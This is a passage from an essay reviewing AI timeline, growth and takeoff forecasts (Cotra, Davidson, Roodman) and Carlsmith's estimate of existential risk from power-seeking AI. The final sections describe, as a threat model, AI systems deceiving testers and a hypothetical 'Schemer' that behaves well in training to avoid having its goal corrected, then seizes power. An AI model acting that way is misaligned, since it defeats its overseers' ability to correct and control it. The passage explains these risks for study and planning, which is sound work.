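He gives no formula for combining them. A plain average of the first three rows is a little under 40% by 2060 and 57% by 2100, so he clearly gave Davidson's figures less weight than the others. He lists them under the burden of proof, as a reason not to be surprised if AI comes soon rather than as a rival estimate. Treating them this way is defensible, since Davidson deliberately ignored how good AI systems were. Karnofsky's figures are close to Cotra's and the survey's, though a little more cautious than either for 2100.

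Karnofsky explains the caution in his post on the biological anchors method. He thought Cotra's dates were more likely to be too late than too early, because clever researchers might find a much more efficient approach than brute-force training. But he also had an intuitive preference for erring on the late side, so he left his estimate close to hers.

### What the short version left out

Karnofsky's post on the method summarizes it fairly. He describes its logic and says that it depends on several extremely uncertain estimates. He gives reasons why the dates could be too late and reasons why they could be too early, for example that it might be impossible to give an AI enough attempts at a task like scientific research. He reports that the technical reviewers disagreed most about task type, his plain-language version of the horizon. He also includes Cotra's chart of the separate forecasts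 but tells readers that he won't explain what each line means.

Karnofsky leaves out the weights, nearly all the FLOP figures and the lifetime anchor. He also tells readers they can "roughly" read the chart as the probability that someone will have developed transformative AI, which blurs the difference between being able to afford it and having built it. His later essay *AI Timelines* summarizes the whole model in one row of a table.

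The most serious omission from Karnofsky's essays is Cotra's ranking of her own doubts. She says that her hardware forecasts were the numbers most likely to be "knowably mistaken", since the semiconductor industry publishes detailed forecasts that she hadn't read. She also says that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main parts. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote both admissions in their comparison of Cotra's inputs with other forecasters'. Karnofsky lists advances in hardware and software among half a dozen uncertain inputs but doesn't say which ones Cotra had barely researched, so his readers wouldn't know which to check.

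### The critics

The best-known criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, who called biological comparisons "the trick that never works". He doubted that knowing how much computation a brain or evolution used would help much in estimating how much a machine would need, because machines work differently. Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that people will build spaceships once they can build ships as large as the moon.

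Yudkowsky also objected to treating new ideas as a steady reduction in the computation needed. One example in *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page on the dispute, is the challenge of playing professional-level Go with 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program. This should be possible if algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half to three and a half years, since ten years of progress would then be worth a factor of about 8 to 16. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train deep networks, and extra computers wouldn't have supplied the missing ideas. Yudkowsky likewise expected new methods to bring transformative AI sooner than Cotra's dates. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones before then.

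In his reply, Karnofsky says Yudkowsky mostly attacked assumptions that the report explicitly doesn't make. Cotra thought transformative AI was more likely to emerge from many interacting projects than from one company's gigantic training run, and she used the single run partly as an upper limit on how hard the problem could be. In a follow-up post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics had named but defends the method as a way to set limits on when transformative AI will arrive.

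This defence works better for the report than for the essays. If the method only sets limits, it can support a claim such as "transformative AI will probably be affordable this century", but it does little to support a date estimate such as "about 50% by 2060".

Karnofsky did the most to publicise Cotra's report, but in the discussion after his reply he said it had made his own timelines longer, because it showed him that some arguments for early dates were weaker than he had thought. He suspected it had shortened other people's.

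Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and criticised its "ecumenical" treatment of the anchors, as recorded in the forum post *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Cotra treats the anchors as rival theories, one of which is roughly right. Roodman points out that estimates of the same quantity can be combined, with more weight on the more precise ones. For example, one anchor might suggest 10³⁰ FLOP and another 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. If they are equally likely rival theories, there is a 26% chance that 10³⁰ or less is enough. If they are independent measurements of one number, the best estimate is 10³³ and the chance falls to 8%. Cotra's approach seems safer here, because most of the anchors share the same estimate of the brain and so aren't independent. But much of the chance of early AI in her model comes from treating the anchors as rivals.

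The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought that the model depended mainly on the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, so that someone could eventually afford any amount of computation. He also wrote that Cotra's forecast for algorithms relied largely on one paper about image recognition, and that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later argued that the model was too confident because Cotra used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges.

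When Alexander changed the inputs himself, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and less to the genome anchor, cut the maximum budget by 90%, and assumed slower economic growth, slower hardware progress and somewhat faster algorithmic progress. He found it suspicious that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, the date that most other people who had looked at the question also favoured.

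Other forecasters thought Cotra's dates were too early. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose entrants included 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. When Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' predictions for hardware, budgets and algorithms into Cotra's model, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Some of those predictions, though made two years after Cotra's, had already proved wrong by 2023, according to Epoch AI's estimates of computing prices and training budgets.

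### Cotra's 2022 revision

By August 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She also raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her most important reason was that she now thought less capable AI might be enough. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. Now she thought it might be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate everything else. Programming also seems easier to learn from quick feedback than most work, so the shorter horizons looked more plausible. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

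Cotra now expected investment, and perhaps AI itself, to speed up research on algorithms. But she did not replace the slow historical rate of algorithmic progress in her model.

### How the model has fared

Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that most of the model has held up well. Progress has come from larger training runs and gradual improvements, as Cotra assumed, and the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. Cotra's forecasts of spending and computing prices were fairly close.

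Her forecast for algorithms was too low. She started from a finding that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network had halved every 16 months, then assumed slower progress, about 30% a year, because transformative AI is a harder and less well-defined goal. According to Epoch AI's data, the real figure was about 200%, or a threefold improvement every year. Alexander explains that image recognition was an easy problem where researchers had already found most of the savings, and that there was far more room for improvement at the frontier.

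Cotra and Davidson had expected hardware, budgets and algorithms together to increase the effective computation behind the best models 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of nearly 700 over six years. Effective computation takes about 22 years to grow by 12 powers of ten at the first rate and about 12 years at the second. When the forecaster John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the predicted date for human-level AI was 2030.

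This also explains why Alexander's earlier experiment was misleadingly reassuring. The fastest algorithmic progress he tried halved the computation needed every 18 months, while a threefold improvement a year halves it every seven or eight months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which makes Cotra's error look even larger.

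Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP, 100,000 times less than Cotra's short-horizon median. Her anchors are based on 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to allow for six years of improvement. At Cotra's rate of 30% a year, this run is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is still below the lifetime anchor. At threefold a year it is equivalent to 7 × 10²⁸, and at sixfold to 5 × 10³⁰, about half the short-horizon median. These figures are rough, since the rate of progress varies by task and small differences compound, but they show that after only six years the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can matter as much as the choice between neighbouring anchors.

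Cotra has since brought her dates forward again. In a later online comment, she compared her timelines with another forecaster's, which implies that she saw a 50% chance by about 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given roughly 10% by then. The two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, because the comment was about a weaker milestone than the model's, which was AI with the impact of the industrial revolution.

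Forecasters still disagree widely. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* contrasts this with the forecast of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project slightly shortened its already short timelines. Its forecasters use the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective computation an automated programmer would require. This is still Cotra's basic approach, but with data from real AI systems instead of biological estimates.

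### Did the short forecast age better?

Nobody can yet judge either forecast by the outcome, since 2036 is ten years away and the world economy is growing far more slowly than Cotra's definition requires. Both near-term probabilities look low beside most current forecasts. Karnofsky's "more than 10%" fits those forecasts a little better than Cotra's 15%, but only because it is a minimum. His median of 2060 fits them less well than her median of about 2050. Even Erdil, whom Forethought cites as someone with long timelines, has a median 15 years earlier than Karnofsky's, though for a somewhat different event.

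The model has also since been more useful than Karnofsky's three numbers, because other people could correct it in a way they couldn't correct his numbers. Crox replaced the wrong inputs in its successor and got 2030. At least one forecaster did much the same with Cotra's own spreadsheet soon after it appeared, and got a similar date. The model gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, so critics can fairly say it isn't strong evidence for either date. But people can at least use it to see what they disagree about, and later measurements settled much of that disagreement.

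The error mattered more for deciding how fast to spend than for deciding whether to fund work on AI at all. For the decision whether to fund, it was enough to know that there was a fair chance of transformative AI within a few decades, and the essays got that across. But a funder who set the pace of spending by the 2060 median would have planned on almost 40 years to build up the field, and the corrected model leaves fewer than ten.

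Even a large change in the forecast may have had little effect on Open Philanthropy's spending. In 2022, Cotra shortened her median timeline by ten years. She wrote that this should in theory shift money towards AI risk from other causes, such as preventing pandemics. In practice, she said, it made no difference to the budget, because her colleagues already wanted to spend more on AI risk and were held back mainly by a shortage of people to find and assess grants.

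## Growth and takeoff: from economic models to a plain argument

A funder preparing for transformative AI needs to know when it might arrive and how fast the world would change afterward. Open Philanthropy had no finished study of takeoff in 2021, so Karnofsky argued from economic history. Roodman and Davidson had studied why the world economy grew faster and faster for thousands of years, why it stopped accelerating, and whether AI could make it accelerate again.

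### Growth that feeds on itself

An economy that grows by 3% every year is growing exponentially: its size changes but its growth rate doesn't. Roodman found that over the long run the rate has risen too. Without its random element, his model is roughly:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output and s is a constant. If B were zero, growth would be steady. The figures in Roodman's post imply that B is about 0.56, so the growth rate rises by nearly half each time the economy doubles, and every doubling takes less time than the one before. If one takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9. The infinite series of doublings adds up to only about 62 years, so the curve can reach infinity by a particular date.

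Roodman added random shocks to the model, partly in the hope of making infinity possible but not inevitable. This barely helped, and the fitted model still put the explosion between 2031 and 2063 with 95% confidence.

He uses a toy economy to show where the acceleration comes from. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people double the first three over a generation, output doubles. If they also double technology, each unit of the other three produces twice as much, so output rises to 4. They now have four times as much to reinvest, so all four grow from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Another round would take it to 1,764. If technology stayed at 1, output would go from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

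Technology is the deciding factor in growth because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can copy the first one's designs.

There are good reasons not to trust the curve too far. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, tongue in cheek, predicted an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and then fell by half. Roodman's own model fits the industrial revolution poorly, since output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of his simulations from earlier data. Growth since 1990 has also been slower than the model predicts. Davidson points out that models of this kind typically imply that growth should already be about 7% a year. When he corrected for this, the date at which growth reaches 30% became about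 40 years later. Roodman's median for that date was 2043.

### The equation for ideas

Davidson wanted to know why growth had stopped accelerating. He thinks the best explanation of modern growth comes from a family of models that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Their central equation describes how people produce ideas. In a simple version:

new technology per year = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of people looking for ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ captures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the search. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

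growth rate of technology = δ × L ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For example, if 1−φ is 2, each doubling of technology quadruples the number of researchers needed to keep it growing at the same rate.

So growth accelerates only if better technology adds researchers faster than new ideas get harder to find. In this example, each doubling of technology has to more than quadruple the number of people looking for ideas. That was possible when most people lived near subsistence, because better farming fed more people, who then worked and had ideas. Davidson's more general condition is that growth accelerates when doubling every input that can be increased by reinvesting output would more than double output.

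Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. More output no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop. If the number of researchers grows at a fixed rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at n ÷ (1−φ). With 1% more researchers a year and the same value of φ as before, technology improves by 0.5% a year. When population growth slows, technology improves more slowly too. In his shorter post on the report, Davidson gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will take about 50 years to double, compared with 20 to 30 years now.

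AI could restore the loop if it could replace human workers. People could spend output on more AI workers, which would produce more output and more ideas, including ideas for cheaper AI workers. The research workforce would then grow at an accelerating rate, which could more than offset even a steep rise in the difficulty of finding ideas.

Davidson also makes the point without relying on ancient history. If the world's workers were given a billion laptops, output would rise, but by the tenth billion nobody would be left to use them. If AI could do any job a person does with a laptop, more machines would keep adding to output. Many standard growth models predict explosive growth once economists add this assumption.

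The historical evidence for the loop is suggestive but thin. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE and found that their ranking by initial population exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. The rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times, but five regions is a small sample. The early data are so uncertain that growth may not have accelerated at all between 5000 BCE and 1500. Most papers on the subject attribute faster growth to a one-off shift around the industrial revolution, which gives less reason to expect another.

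### Davidson's odds

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that it then raises growth to 30% a year. Both inputs are minimums, and in the guide to the report's appendices he puts the overall chance at about 30%. Replacing the first input with Karnofsky's two-thirds chance of PASTA, and keeping the second at one in three, would give about 22%.

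Economists who had considered growth to 2100 were far more sceptical. In the survey Davidson cites, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year. Davidson answers that few respondents specialised in such long forecasts, and that the surveyors showed them only data from 1900 onwards and didn't mention AI. These points weaken the survey as evidence against him, but they don't show that better-informed economists would agree with him.

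Davidson takes the absence of early signs of explosive growth more seriously. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether information technology was pushing the American economy towards it. Five suggested that it wasn't, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. Because of this, Davidson lowered his odds of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed them for the second half of the century.

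### Food and atoms

Karnofsky used a thought experiment in place of the equations. In *The Duplicator*, he imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. A copy of a leading biologist could run the experiments the original had no time for, and copies of a chief executive could work at every level of the company. Copying would also let more output lead to more people again, without the twenty years it takes to raise a child.

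A series of drawings explains the loop. Two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles production, so food rises to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 units, enough for eight people. Those eight have eight ideas, each of which raises production by half:

8 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 205

In the first round food grew fourfold, and in the second it grew almost 26-fold, even though each idea increased it by 50% instead of doubling it. Karnofsky explains in a footnote that the smaller gain represents ideas becoming harder to find. So the drawings include the main complication in Davidson's equation, though a reader who skips the footnotes could easily miss it.

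This result depends on the choice of 50%, however. If each of the eight ideas had raised production by 10%, food would have gone from 8 units to about 17, and growth would have slowed from fourfold to twofold. Growth stays fourfold if each idea raises production by about 19%. The drawings show that growth can accelerate while ideas lose value, as long as the number of ideas rises fast enough. Whether the number rises fast enough in practice depends on the real value of φ, which can't be determined from a drawing. The drawings also omit land and other fixed resources, and don't show how long each round takes.

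In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that today's steady growth is the strange part. If the economy grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it multiplies by:

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

A high estimate of the number of atoms in the galaxy is about 5 × 10⁶⁹. People couldn't travel beyond the galaxy in that time, even at the speed of light, so they would need to get about six of today's world economies out of every atom. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20.

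Some readers objected that output measures value, which needn't require more material. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replies by imagining one person for every atom in the galaxy, each getting as much value every second for a year as the world economy now produces in a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would pass that total within about 9,150 years. He concedes that he never meant the argument as a mathematical proof, but asks why anyone would expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another hundred centuries.

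This calculation is convincing over 10,000 years, but a donor can infer very little from it about the next fifty. Growth could fade gradually, and Davidson thinks it probably will if nobody builds advanced AI. Karnofsky lists stagnation and collapse alongside explosion as ways the present trend could end. The calculation removes one reason for dismissing explosive growth, the feeling that 2 or 3% a year is simply normal, but a separate argument is needed to show that an explosion is likely.

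### PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky defines PASTA as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many. He imagines developers training some AIs to write papers or design experiments, others to check the results for errors and originality, and "manager" AIs to assign the work. Developers might also create PASTA without intending to, by building AI tools for separate purposes that together could do everything in research that used to require a person.

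PASTA plays the same role in the argument as the Duplicator. Computers already helped with research in 2021, but people still had to do the parts computers couldn't, so the pace depended on the number of researchers. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems. Karnofsky says AI would only need to be as good as people at making more PASTA systems. It wouldn't need to match people at everything or go through an "intelligence explosion" in which it repeatedly redesigns itself to be cleverer.

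Davidson's condition is more demanding. He thinks growth of 30% a year would require AI to replace people in most jobs, including starting businesses and running factories as well as doing research. Karnofsky is mostly concerned with an explosion in technology, so he can accept a narrower kind of AI, but the growth models then give his argument less support.

The essays also state the conclusion more strongly than the report does. In his Cold Takes summary of the series, Karnofsky writes that standard growth models imply that any technology that fully automates innovation would cause an "economic singularity" this century. Davidson found that many models predict explosive growth under plausible assumptions, but he doubted that the models captured everything and put the chance at more than one in three. Karnofsky's summary links to the report but does not give those odds.

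### The takeoff report

Karnofsky's essays describe what might happen after PASTA, but they don't estimate how long the world would have between very useful AI and AI that can do everything. Davidson (2023) gave an estimate in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published that June, almost two years after the series ended.

He measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that employers would profit from switching and could do it within a year if they prioritized it. AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

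The method extends Cotra's. Davidson first estimates how much more "effective compute" it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first, where:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he thinks anything from 10 to 100 million times is plausible. He then simulates how quickly developers would close the gap. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on algorithms and chips, and it makes the economy richer, so companies can spend more on training.

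| Stage of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Fuller model, with no help from AI | 12 |
| Fuller model, with AI speeding up research and growth | 5 |
| Median after allowing for uncertainty in the inputs | 3 |

The first row divides four powers of ten (a factor of 10,000) by the growth in effective compute, which is about half a power of ten a year. The drop from 12 years to 5 shows how much the result depends on AI helping with its own development. The median then falls to 3 years, partly because very large gaps are impossible if advanced AI turns out to be fairly easy to train, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

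Three years is the middle of a wide range. Allowing for some things the model leaves out, Davidson personally estimates a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20 years. He thinks AI that far surpasses people would probably follow within another year.

This report also got a popular version, written by Scott Alexander rather than Karnofsky. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope has no sudden drops but is still too dangerous to try.

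The takeoff estimate gives funders a figure for how much warning they would get, which the 2021 essays lacked. In those essays, Karnofsky argued that the world might change very fast after PASTA and that people should therefore prepare early. If the warning period is about three years, a donor who waits until AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work will have little time to hire researchers and set up organisations. With twelve years, waiting would be much less risky.

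### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Electrification took from about 1880 to 1950 in Britain and the United States, as factories replaced steam power and cables reached homes. If growth were ten times as fast, the same change would have to take seven years. Much of the original delay had nothing to do with the technology, and sceptics expect similar delays with AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still transform society. They expect AI to take decades to do so, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and laws have to change first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but still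 expect people and organisations to determine the pace of change. They say many heads of AI companies assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles, and they criticise that assumption.

Davidson had anticipated much of this in 2021. He replied that removing any obstacle would bring enormous rewards, and that only one country would need to do it. Large economies have also grown by 10% a year, and some businesses grow by 30%. Those examples are weaker than they look, because the fastest-growing countries were copying technology that already existed elsewhere, and a growing business can hire people and buy parts from an economy much larger than itself. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but admitted that he had spent "very little time" on the question, which is probably the most important one in the report.

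The takeoff report can't settle the matter either, because it leaves out most delays in putting AI to use. Its three-year figure is about what AI could readily do, and the economy might take much longer to adopt it.

Slow adoption, though, weakens the case for explosive growth more than the case for worrying about AI. An AI company can use its own systems for research long before hospitals or courts adopt them. Davidson thinks that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely also disempower humanity if it wanted to. That wouldn't require growth to reach 30% in any year. Slow adoption does give institutions more time to adapt, and Kapoor and colleagues want to use that time to make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against the risks.

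### Could AI speed up AI research?

Davidson's takeoff forecast depends most on AI accelerating its own development, an effect he expects to grow as AI takes over more of the research. He thinks that once AI can do all cognitive tasks as well as a professional, it would multiply the effort going into better algorithms more than tenfold. This is his main reason for expecting AI far beyond human ability soon afterwards.

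Steady progress before then wouldn't refute the forecast. In the equation for ideas, technology grows at a steady rate when research effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If a developer's algorithms double in quality every year and 1−φ is 2, as before, the developer needs four times as much research effort each year to keep up that pace. AI could supply most of the increase, and an outsider couldn't tell this from the trend alone.

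Kapoor and colleagues list the prospects for AI improving itself among the questions that need better evidence. Alexander writes in *My AI Opinions* that the speed of self-improvement is one of the biggest gaps in his forecast, and he doubts anyone else knows the answer. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a company has far more AI researchers than computers for their experiments. He thinks progress could "fizzle out completely" for lack of computation, or accelerate almost without limit.

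## Catastrophe: what became of the estimate for power-seeking AI

People worry about fast progress in AI mainly because they might lose control of the systems behind it. Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 5% by 2070, but Karnofsky made little use of that number in his essays. He published two essays that describe the danger without giving odds. The first, a 2021 guest essay by Cotra, illustrates it with an eight-year-old who has to hire a chief executive. The second, which he wrote himself in 2022, is about how AI systems could defeat humanity in an open conflict.

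### Why an AI system might seek power

Carlsmith starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system that makes plans would by default have reasons to gain power and keep it. This makes losing control of AI different from an ordinary industrial disaster. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also actively resist people's efforts to fix the problem.

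Carlsmith calls the best-known argument for worrying suggestive but far from airtight. The argument is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should think twice before building something more intelligent than themselves. But chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will shape the AI systems they build.

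### The six premises

The report concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

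1. By 2070, developers will be able to build APS systems at a price someone can afford: 65%. Carlsmith doesn't argue for this figure, which he bases on Open Philanthropy's other research and on expert and personal opinion.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%. His main doubt is that collections of specialised tools might do the same work without planning anything.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%. He expects testing to expose many dangerous systems, though some might deceive their testers, and some developers might take the risk knowingly.
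4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total: 65%. That is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be: 95%.

The chance that all six are true is the product:

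0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The fifth premise depends on how people respond to the first serious accidents. Carlsmith points out that nuclear plant accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too far, and that people have so far refrained from cloning humans. A frightening AI failure might lead to recalls, new laws or a worldwide ban. But if AI improves very quickly, there may be no time to respond. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years after release, until it had a good chance of seizing power.

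Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on the total. When he tried low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises, such as someone releasing a dangerous system by accident.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Fairly modest changes to two of them would be enough. If the third rises from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55%, the total doubles:

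0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.11

He had told one reviewer that he was considering revising the fifth, because worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may tend to be those where it takes over completely.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviewers agreed to make theirs public, and Carlsmith published them with the reviewers' comments in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%.

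The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest figure. He put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%, and wanted a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gave the highest. Soares explains in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he doesn't expect useful warnings, because few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also doubts that people would heed a warning. He predicted that governments wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though Covid cost about $10 trillion. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but thought the reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island counted against Soares's view.

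Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wasn't one of the twelve, assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got an overall estimate of 3%, then about 4% after deciding he had set the probability of the fourth premise too low.

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have 21 superforecasters estimate the probability of each premise. Carlsmith gives their final medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Each cumulative figure below is the product of that premise's median and the medians before it.

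| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running total | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

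The superforecasters' combined probability for the first three premises is twice Carlsmith's, and for the first four the two are close. Their final estimates differ almost entirely because they disagree about whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to a permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith puts the chance at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%.

When the superforecasters estimated the overall chance directly, they said 1%. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards them, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their record is less proven on questions about the distant future, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, on which good forecasters have no special authority. That is reasonable, but the fifth premise is a forecast about how people and institutions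 respond to danger, so he has less reason to discount their view of it.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares also objected to the method of multiplying the probabilities of each step, because people who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50%. Three such steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the number of steps. He added that survival can also require several things to go right. If people need enough time to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a careful research culture, and these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

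Carlsmith replied that some claims really do need many things to be true, and that multiplying is the right way to estimate their probability. His example was being struck by lightning during a shark attack, shortly after winning the lottery. An argument with fewer steps can hide how much it assumes, so he thought arguments should be divided where the real uncertainties lie. He had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. But he admitted that he was too used to the six-premise version for this to be much of a test.

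The reviews partly support Soares. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, was surprised that his probabilities for the premises multiplied to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. The superforecasters' direct estimate was also about five times the product of their medians, although the product of group medians needn't match the group's direct estimate. So multiplying premise probabilities may well make people's estimates several times lower. But it can't explain most of the disagreement, because Soares's own rough numbers for all six premises multiply to about 69%.

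### What the 2021 series used instead

The summary page of the series on Cold Takes gives no probability of catastrophe. On that page, Karnofsky writes that if PASTA systems are misaligned, things could "very quickly go sideways", and he mentions Carlsmith only in the acknowledgements. The essay that introduces PASTA draws on Carlsmith's report, which estimates the odds of catastrophe, but the odds Karnofsky gives in the series are for when PASTA will arrive and whether this is the most important century.

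When Carlsmith announced the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that it gave his personal views, not Open Philanthropy's. Karnofsky summarised Cotra's draft on timelines despite a similar warning, so the warning alone may not explain why he held back on Carlsmith's estimate. Perhaps he didn't need it, because his thesis was that this century could decide the long-run future, which would be true whether AI turned out well or badly.

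The explanation of the danger came from Cotra (2021), *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, published on Cold Takes that September. Karnofsky and Berger singled out only this essay when they described the series in their review of the year.

Cotra asks readers to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a trillion-dollar company, with no trusted adult to help. The child has to hire someone to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some candidates are "Saints", who really want to help. Others are "Sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or "Schemers", who want the company for their own purposes. All of them can pass any test an eight-year-old could devise. The best-sounding business plan may be terrible, and a Schemer given a trial period will behave perfectly until the job is permanent.

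The child stands for the people who train AI. In deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, developers repeatedly adjust a network of artificial neurons so that it scores better on examples, rather than writing its rules themselves. They know little about how the resulting network works. Cotra illustrates the problem with an invented object, a "thneeb". If every thneeb in the training examples is red, people will still tend to recognise one by its shape, but a network will probably use colour. Both rules fit every example, so a good score doesn't show which one the network has learned.

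A powerful system could likewise earn good scores while pursuing the wrong goal. Cotra's example of a Schemer is a system trained to design drugs. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so the system comes to value that knowledge for its own sake. Later it learns enough about the world to realise that it is in training and that its trainers would change its goal if they noticed it. So it designs excellent drugs until nobody can control it, then turns to experiments that serve its own goal.

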